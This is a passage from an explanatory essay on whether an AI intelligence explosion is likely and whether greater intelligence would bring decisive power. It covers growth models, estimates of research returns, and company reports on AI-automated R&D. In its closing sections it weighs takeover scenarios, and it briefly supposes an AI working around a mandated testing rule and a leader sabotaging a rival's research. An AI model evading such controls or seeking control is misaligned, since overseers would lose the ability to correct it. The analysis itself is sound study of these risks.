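An explosion therefore needs sufficient returns on both efficiency and capability, and a surplus on one does not make up for a shortfall on the other. Tadepalli's estimates put the weaker of the two almost exactly on the threshold. The model includes only the compute a company uses to run AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments or training would be a further obstacle.

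### Generation time

The standard model treats improvement as continuous, with every small gain immediately used to produce further gains. In practice, a company trains and tests an AI model before using it to help build the next one. Ord's paper is about the difference this makes. He calls the length of one full round of this loop its generation time.

In singular growth, a quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date. Software can't improve this way if every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, because only a finite number of rounds can finish before that date and each adds a finite improvement, however large.

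Generation time therefore has to shrink toward zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. If the first round takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. If rounds instead take a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they also shrink toward zero, but their total length has no limit, so a company could never finish infinitely many in a finite time. It would finish 82 rounds in the first five years and more than 12,000 in the first ten.

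Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the improvements add up to an unlimited amount. The second condition is easy to meet, since adding the same small amount in every round is enough. But if the rounds shrink too slowly to meet the first condition, no amount of improvement per round can make growth singular.

In the fastest worked case, *r* is 1.9. If the software improves only once every three months, at the rate the formula gives for its current efficiency, it is about 50 times as efficient after three years and nine months as it was at the start. By then, efficiency in the continuous model has already become infinite. After five years, the software is more than ten thousand times as efficient as it was at the start. Growth is still faster than exponential, because each round multiplies efficiency by more than the last, but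 efficiency never becomes infinite.

In the standard formula, growth faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord concludes that when improvement comes in rounds, the default becomes faster-than-exponential growth with no singularity. His example is a monthly growth rate that rises from 10% to 20%, then 30%, and so on. This pattern can continue forever without reaching a singularity, though someone who knew only the standard formula might think it was approaching one. It would still multiply the starting level by about 310 in the first year.

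An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord describes, supposed that AI systems could keep shortening the rounds of improvement. In the model, AI researchers work on doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the faster researchers need only one year for the second and six months for the third. If this pattern continued, speed would grow without limit within four years. Thorstad's figures on chip research show why real hardware has not behaved this way.

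Software looks more promising. Eth and Davidson suggest that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a run could take a third of the time and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. They argue that as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time could eventually approach zero. That may be enough for very rapid progress, but it isn't enough for singular growth, because rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also approach zero, yet their total length has no limit. Ord also expects training time to stop falling well above zero.

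Some improvement loops are already very short. An AI agent can revise its own instructions and tools in seconds, whereas a better way to train a model takes months to try out and a new kind of chipmaking machine takes decades. Ord thinks the shortest loops cover too little of the process to produce much progress on their own. An agent that keeps redesigning its tools around the same underlying model will soon run out of useful changes.

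Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit with a different model. His counterpart to Fermi's *k* compares the boost an AI improvement gives to later research with the rate at which research gets harder. If that number is 2 and a development cycle takes six months, the effect of a small extra improvement can at most double every six months, however much research a company does in each cycle. To go faster, the company has to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

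### Ceilings and the phases of an explosion

As far as Ord knows, nobody in the field expects the infinities to be real. He thinks something will stop the process, and he lists several possible limits. Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments to learn about the world, and can't forecast a chaotic system very far ahead. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have limits well below what physics allows. Some skills may depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, so AI systems have no data to learn them from. Or the process may stall much earlier because of a weakness in the AI that began it. An explosion that ends at one of these lower limits could leave AI systems far from all-knowing.

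Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling to get a plausible sequence of events. At first, AI progress is exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential for a while. Once rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally it levels off. The singular models might describe the second phase very well and then stop fitting. This sequence assumes that each round improves the system by about the same percentage, which Ord finds plausible but does not prove.

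The acceleration can end long before software reaches its limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls by an equal amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, and if it starts at 1.9, after a little less than half. They caution that *r* could decline differently in reality, but any finite limit requires it to fall below 1 before software reaches that limit.

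Acceleration can also stop because AI is good at improving only part of the software. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose two procedures each use half the computing power in a training run, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce the computing power it needs to zero, the whole run becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would look explosive for a few rounds and then stall until someone improved the other procedure.

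### What the models measure

Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can depend on the units, as the chess ratings showed. Singular growth, in which a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, depends less on the units. The quantity's logarithm also passes every finite level before that date, so switching between a linear and a logarithmic scale can't create or remove a singularity.

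Progress can be a singularity on one scale but not on another that has a maximum. Ord considers a system whose average time between mistakes rises to infinity on a certain date. There is a singularity in the time between mistakes, but the percentage of answers the system gets right only rises to 100%.

This is a practical problem because a popular measure of AI progress, METR's "time horizon", resembles the average time between mistakes. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. A model with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be unable to learn from experience as people do, or to come up with original ideas.

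Software efficiency has a similar weakness because, as with Chalmers's example of programming, the loop needs only the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues expect that broader abilities could lag behind, particularly on tasks where the AI's success is hard to check quickly. For example, a plan for winning over a population is harder to test than an algorithm.

### What this means for inevitability

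When *r* is close to 1, whether it is above or below 1 greatly changes the model's long-run outcome but has little effect on the next decade. With β at 0.5, progress slows down forever if λ is 0.49, but the model reaches infinity after about 145 years if λ is 0.51. Yet a thousandfold improvement takes 10.3 years in the first case and 9.7 years in the second, a difference of about seven months. No measurement of AI research is nearly accurate enough to tell the two cases apart.

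Better data on *r* would provide evidence about singular growth, but couldn't confirm it or rule it out. Under the standard formula, a company that measures *r* at 1.2 can conclude that a singularity is coming, but only because the formula assumes that λ and β never change. Ord shows that without such an assumption, singular growth depends on the entire course of the curve, so slow progress later can cancel today's acceleration, and a later surge can make up for a slow start. He suggests also tracking how *r* is changing and how far generation time can fall, and perhaps requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

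This is a reason not to be certain either that an explosion will happen or that it won't. Fast progress doesn't settle the question either. Burtsev points out that a company with enough staff and chips can advance quickly even with weak feedback, while a strengthening loop may at first look like ordinary progress. Even accurate figures from every company might mislead. If each improvement at one of two companies leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and, through published papers and departing staff, 0.4 at its rival, each company's own loop is below 1. But every improvement leads to 1.1 more across the two companies, so improvements multiply.

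Loss of control doesn't require singular growth, or even acceleration. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times faster but doesn't otherwise change the curve. During a three-month safety review, AI would then advance as much as it now does in two and a half years, and laws and public understanding would fall behind even faster.

The quantities in these models also depend partly on what people do. Eth and Davidson write that even if an explosion is the expected default, that "does not make it a foregone conclusion", because the actions leading up to it would all be human choices. They imagine people restricting AI research when progress seems too fast and relaxing the restrictions when it slows, as governments tightened and loosened lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

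Some restrictions would only delay a singularity, while others could prevent one. In the worked case with *r* at 1.2, halving the hardware for AI research postpones the singularity from about 15 years to about 23, but it leaves *r* unchanged. A rule that people must test each new model for three months before it works on its successor would set a minimum time between generations, which would rule out singular growth as long as everyone kept to it. But Yudkowsky notes that an AI might look for a way around an obstacle, whereas a pile of uranium does not try to push a control rod back out. The rule also would not limit how much the software improves in each round. In the example with three-month rounds, the round that ends at the five-year mark makes the software more than five times as efficient, so testers would have the same three months to understand a much bigger change.

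## What the measurements of those returns show

To measure *r* directly, somebody would have to watch AI systems do all of a company's research for several years. Since that hasn't happened yet, economists estimate *r* from what human researchers have achieved, or look for signs of the feedback loop at companies where AI already does part of the work.

### Estimates from past research

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill compared software progress with growth in research labor in three subfields of AI. They measured labor by counting the people who had published in each. Chan and colleagues report their central estimates of *r* as between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean that progress accelerates once AI does all the research.

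Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho had made a similar estimate for computer chess in 2024, and Davidson and Houlden made one based on computer vision. Tadepalli compares them:

| Estimate | Field | Central *r* | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
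| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the range for language models, the most relevant field, lies entirely above 1, and its lower end is close to that threshold. For Ho and Whitfill's third subfield, the range is 0.38 to 2.71, which is compatible with anything from progress that quickly slows to a very fast explosion.

Chan and colleagues use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's figures to estimate how fast an explosion might be. They assume that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If *r* stays the same and nothing else slows progress, it is ten times as fast after about 17 months as at the start.

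The average value of λ, the exponent on research labor, is 1.40, although it can't exceed 1 in the standard model. A likely explanation is that the number of authors grew more slowly than the real research effort, or that some of the progress attributed to researchers came from growing computing power. If we keep the same *r* but reduce λ to 1, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still fast, but the timetable depends on λ as well as *r*.

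The growth in computing power is probably the most serious problem with these estimates. Some algorithms, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are much more useful in large training runs than in small ones. So some past software progress may have been possible only because companies kept buying chips, in which case *r* would be lower if they stopped. But most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the initial training, such as giving a model better tools, and including these could raise *r*.

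### Whether compute has been a bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu studied whether research labor can replace computing power. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution (above 1 for substitutes, below 1 for complements) from how the companies changed their mix of labor and computing power.

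The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58 when the analysis counted all research compute, and −0.10 when it counted only experiments close to the size of the leading models. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model used, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The first result allows a software intelligence explosion, and the second practically rules one out.

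Both results come from the same history. As computing power got cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that it took up a growing share of their spending, as we would expect if it could replace labor. But leading models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

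We can't determine from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the companies, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they were studying. The ratio is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

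The elasticity estimate from the first version seems less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they write that their checks gave qualitatively similar results. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. When they used only the data from 2020 onward, it was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. The evidence that labor can replace compute is therefore weaker than the estimate of 2.58 suggests.

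An experiment inside a company would be much more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labor and compute, perhaps with AI systems supplying the labor to save money. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How much each new model has to help

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model increases research productivity, and how large that increase would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. This approach doesn't require knowing exactly how labor, compute and AI combine. They measure a model's capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale.

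In their calculation, the efficiency of AI algorithms has been tripling every year, and so have the inputs to research, such as staff and chips. Each tripling of efficiency has therefore taken about three times the research effort of the one before. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For AI to keep progress going by itself, a seven-point gain must therefore triple research productivity, which is about 15% per point (ln 3 ÷ 7.1 ≈ 0.15). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach the threshold.

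The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model that Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that it gave no gain then. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09). To meet the threshold over the same period, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

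Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is very rough. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and research output should rise by less than staff productivity because research also needs compute. The staff were also describing their work with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity gain and the 16 points don't quite match. Because of the first two problems, the true figure is probably below 9%.

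But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point appears to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If productivity doubled over the first ten points and again over the last six, the average would still be 9%, but the recent gain would be nearly 12% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon.

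The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It depends on the estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates. One from 2026 is tenfold and covers all the software that goes into a model. If we use that figure and change nothing else, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the loop has already passed. With an estimate of 2.5-fold for the initial training of the largest models, the threshold rises to about 18%. It would also be higher if research inputs are now more than tripling each year. They may well be, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

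### Wider abilities and cheaper running

Tadepalli's results depend on the same uncertain rate. An explosion in the model requires returns above 1 on both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (how few resources it uses to do them). The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than the time horizon and none that is longer. To estimate how much work is in tasks of each length, Tadepalli uses the time that skilled people took on 96 of METR's tasks. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Because companies were also using more compute, Tadepalli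 attributes only 46% of the growth in the time horizon to software.

The estimate of how much work is in long tasks is uncertain, because only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli fits the same curve to every task longer than an hour, the returns on capability fall from 3.45 to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold, but not comfortably. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they can't show how soon AI will be able to decide which research is worth doing.

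Tadepalli measures efficiency by combining four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. The most heavily weighted estimate is based on the price of running openly available models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, that price fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. In the lowest estimate, improvements that work equally well at any scale made training only 2.6 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The combined figure is about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading companies grew almost as fast, by about 2.4-fold a year, so the returns are just above 1. They would have been about 1.4 if Tadepalli had used only the price estimate, and about 0.1 with only the lowest.

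To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different set of plausible inputs. The 95% range was 0.60 to 8.22 for the returns on capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for the returns on efficiency. An explosion happened in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not.

| Assumed efficiency progress | Simulations with an explosion |
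| --- | --- |
| Slowest fifth | 0% |
| All simulations | 49% |
| Fastest fifth | 85% |

Someone who knew only how quickly AI was becoming cheaper to run could think an explosion anything from impossible to very likely, depending on the rate. Tadepalli calculates that learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

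The 49% is the share of simulations that produced an explosion, not the probability of one. Tadepalli chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. Besides the compute that experiments need, the model leaves out superhuman judgment about what to research, which could help cause an explosion.

Policymakers may be most interested in how close the returns on efficiency are to the threshold. At Tadepalli's central estimate, reducing those returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model, however fast capability improved. But if the estimate is slightly too low, a 6% reduction wouldn't be enough.

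### Loops through hardware and the economy

These estimates mostly concern software. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a 2026 column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about their research, combines the software loop with the loops through hardware and the economy. In their model, growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually produces more than a dollar of output. If better software returned 60 cents per dollar spent, and better hardware and higher incomes together returned another 50 cents, none of these effects would be enough alone, but the total of $1.10 would make growth explosive.

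They find that growth would become explosive if AI automated 13% of the tasks in every part of the economy, including research. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Hardware research is especially important because research on chips has run into diminishing returns more slowly than research in other fields. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services.

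The 13% figure is surprisingly low because Davidson and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between tasks, so a huge amount of AI work on some tasks can always make up for slow progress on the rest. This assumption rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do, though Davidson and colleagues believe such bottlenecks are important. They also show that growth can be explosive despite these bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

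The 13% applies to every sector of the economy, so it shouldn't be compared with the 26% of Anthropic's research and development that AI was doing largely on its own by August 2026. Few sectors are anywhere near as automated as an AI company. Explosive growth in this model also doesn't have to be quick, since output might take many decades to become infinite just above the threshold. In another calculation that ignores bottlenecks, Davidson and colleagues find that output becomes infinite within six years if AI automates all software research and a small part of everything else.

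This work weakens the argument that the returns on software research are too low for an intelligence explosion. But these slower loops would give governments and investors more chances to intervene.

### What the companies report

The companies have better data than any outside economist, but they choose what to publish. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

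Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". More lines of code don't necessarily do more, since a program can be long because it is badly written. AI also makes it worthwhile to write some code that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic didn't save four years of work, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to make them.

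Writing code is also only part of a researcher's job. If coding used to take half of the researcher's time and now goes eight times faster, the researcher does the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast. Someone also has to check the extra code.

Asking staff how much faster they work avoids some of these problems but creates others. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a broader survey of technical workers by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier research in which people overestimated how much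 AI was helping them. In a controlled trial in early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

A new trial could check this, but it has become hard to run one. METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment and found that many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial underestimates AI's effect. Some developers also run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but can't give a reliable figure.

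Company surveys need outside scrutiny too. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey used in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were not detailed enough. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

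Anthropic's estimate of how much work AI does with only high-level supervision is more systematic. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The estimated share rose from 1% to 26% in five months, which is remarkably fast. But if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, all the work together would get done only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). AI also helps with the rest, so the actual speedup could be larger. Anthropic has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see which tasks remain.

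Many of the remaining tasks probably require judgment, which a lot of researchers expect to be the hardest to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and had its models suggest a next step. In April 2026, another copy of Claude that could see how the work had turned out preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Yet in 127 cases where the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are getting better at spotting mistakes, but they don't yet choose as well as a researcher who is on the right track.

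OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows a similar pattern. By mid-August, the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. For every eight-hour day its researchers worked, AI agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 such days. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, although the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

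The 3.1 figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced. OpenAI says its overall progress probably won't keep up with these figures because research has many other bottlenecks. It still believes AI is speeding up its research considerably, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

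OpenAI's report also shows that a company can interrupt this process. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security. In August, it tightened restrictions on a model called Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59%, but researchers moved most of it to other models, so the total hardly changed. Restricting one model therefore did little to reduce the amount of AI research OpenAI was doing.

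### From faster staff to faster progress

Even if everyone at Anthropic produced four times as much, its models would not improve four times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time. Estimates of the difference vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress this way would require a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it had observed. The post suggests that making the staff work about five times as fast would be enough. If that is right, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace of progress.

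METR later investigated the pace of progress, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to a summary by Globaia, METR interviewed staff and examined internal data, including the benchmark scores of unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. AI contributed mostly by helping human researchers, because it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

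This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop is having a real effect. It also makes Anthropic's fortyfold estimate look too cautious, unless its staff became far more productive between spring and October or progress on well-specified tasks sped up much more than progress overall. But doubling the pace of progress is a long way from an intelligence explosion, because five years of progress would still take two and a half years rather than a few months.

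Progress can also speed up without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, ten months before Anthropic released its first coding agent. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The speedup looks like the result of a good new idea rather than a feedback loop, and a single idea doesn't keep speeding up progress forever. To distinguish the two, we would need to know whether progress still accelerates when a company stops adding staff and chips, and none of the leading companies has stopped.

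Forecasts reflect this uncertainty. In a METR study published in August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would speed up threefold by 2029. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events, put the chance at 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, and the METR study came before most of the evidence from inside the companies, so forecasters might well give higher numbers today. The measurements justify taking seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion within a few years, but they don't justify treating it as certain, because so many of the estimates are close to the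 threshold and have wide ranges around them.

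## Whether much greater intelligence would bring control of human affairs

If one company's AI research set off an intelligence explosion, the company would have much better AI systems than anybody else, but neither it nor the systems would govern anything yet. The step from great intelligence to decisive power is the fourth of the five links, and it needs its own argument, of which Bostrom's is the best known.

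### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination. He argues in *Superintelligence* that a head start of only months could provide one, because the first project could use the time to stop its rivals from catching up. The result would be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. He thinks that whether a project gets such a lead depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the transition takes a few days, two projects are unlikely to be going through it at the same time, but if it takes decades, several probably will be, and none is likely to get far ahead.

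Later writers have sometimes dropped this condition. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner simply states that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a forum post about the argument that the United States must build powerful AI before China does, identifies this claim as a premise that needs separate analysis.

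The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 until 1949, and it did not use them to rule the world. It is debatable whether it could have, since it had only a few bombs in the first year and the Soviet Union had just survived losing a huge amount of territory and much of its army. So even a weapon that no rival has may not be decisive, and its owner has to be willing to use it before rivals catch up.

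### How a three-month lead can grow

A short lead can turn into a long one if progress speeds up at a certain level of ability. Suppose research goes ten times faster once a company's AI systems reach some threshold, and the leader gets there three months before its follower. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as would have taken 30 months at the ordinary rate. Both companies then advance at the faster rate, so the gap stays at 30 months of ordinary progress.

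The gap closes again if progress reaches a limit early. The last column below assumes that AI systems can improve by at most the equivalent of 20 months of ordinary progress beyond the threshold.

| Months since the leader reached the threshold | Gap with no ceiling, in months of ordinary progress | Gap with a ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 |
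| 5 | 30 | 0 |

Even with no ceiling, the follower always reaches the leader's current level three months later. A hundredfold speedup would fit 25 years of ordinary progress into those three months, but the leader would still have only three months to do something the follower couldn't undo. That might be plenty of time to break into the follower's computers and sabotage its research, but it isn't much time to build an army.

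The result also depends on the follower's resources and on how well the leader keeps its secrets. If the follower has fewer chips and speeds up only fivefold, the gap doubles to 60 months over the next half year. If rivals can copy each of the leader's advances within a month, the gap never exceeds 10 months.

### Whether the gains stay within one project

Hanson expected rivals to copy one another a lot. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap widens when a few design choices are crucial and when early wins make later ones easier. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards that help them use what leaks, and when they need one another's products, since a winner's suppliers then gain too.

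In his collection with Yudkowsky, Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but that the winners in farming and industry pulled ahead by much less. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily over time. He also thought that a few key insights are rarely enough to make a tool effective. It takes thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tool, and a secretive project would lack that community.

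Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrases a similar view he often heard in conversation, that growth will be continuous and spread over many projects, that trade and theft will carry technology between them, and that coalitions will form against any front-runner. Its supporters told him that one project could take over the world only if it had more power to innovate than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo replies that one project could have that much power after an intelligence explosion. He accepts that this did not happen in the Industrial Revolution, which concentrated power in a few leading nations that kept one another in check.

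Hanson's argument counts against a single dominant AI project more than it counts against AI takeover. As Hanson himself wrote, farmers displaced hunters. Farming techniques spread from one farming people to the next, but that did the hunters little good. Similarly, if dozens of AI projects share their improvements, no single project will dominate the others, but people could still lose control to AI systems collectively.

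Ben Hoffman made the conditions for a single winner more precise in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. Recursive self-improvement has to be the fastest way for an AI to improve. If an AI could improve faster by trading with the rest of the economy, its progress would depend on everyone else's. The gains also have to stay within one project. If projects share or license their algorithms, anyone with enough money can put together a leading AI, and a single winner becomes unlikely.

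In Hoffman's model, an AI must write its own software and buy its hardware, so at every moment it divides its effort between improving its algorithms and earning money for more computers. If software enters the formula for intelligence with exponent α and hardware with exponent β, the AI improves fastest when it spends a share α/(α + β) of its effort on its algorithms. That share is half if software and hardware matter equally. If hardware matters twice as much, the AI spends a third of its effort on its algorithms and two-thirds working for customers. The closer the share is to 1, the more the process resembles a single AI improving itself in private.

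This share doesn't depend on how fast hardware gets cheaper or how much the AI's work earns. But the model assumes that an AI can always buy more hardware at the going price. If chips are scarce, extra earnings may mostly drive up their price, and a project that already owns many chips has a lead that its rivals can't close by spending more. Trade also doesn't make the traders equal, since a company could sell to the whole world and still grow much faster than its customers.

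### How far apart the leaders are

The spread of AI improvements is easiest to measure by comparing closed models, which companies run on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on November 4. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

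Open-weight models seem to be further behind closed ones in hacking, which matters more for taking control. In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model matched closed models from six to seven months before. Earlier that year, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

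Keeping a model private hasn't kept its abilities rare for long. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) recounts that by June, the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, including the United States and Britain, had concluded that nobody could limit such abilities to well-meaning users any longer. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also had strong hacking abilities. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking.

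Companies can also catch up by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. American companies accuse Chinese ones of relying on it and have strengthened their defenses. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column on a Chinese news site, 佘 (2026) points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared after those defenses went up, and credits the original design work of its developer, Moonshot AI. If that is right, a leader can't protect its position just by guarding its secrets, because rivals will find many of the same improvements themselves.

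The leading closed models are even closer together. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in late October 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These ties suggest that no developer has a decisive strategic advantage.

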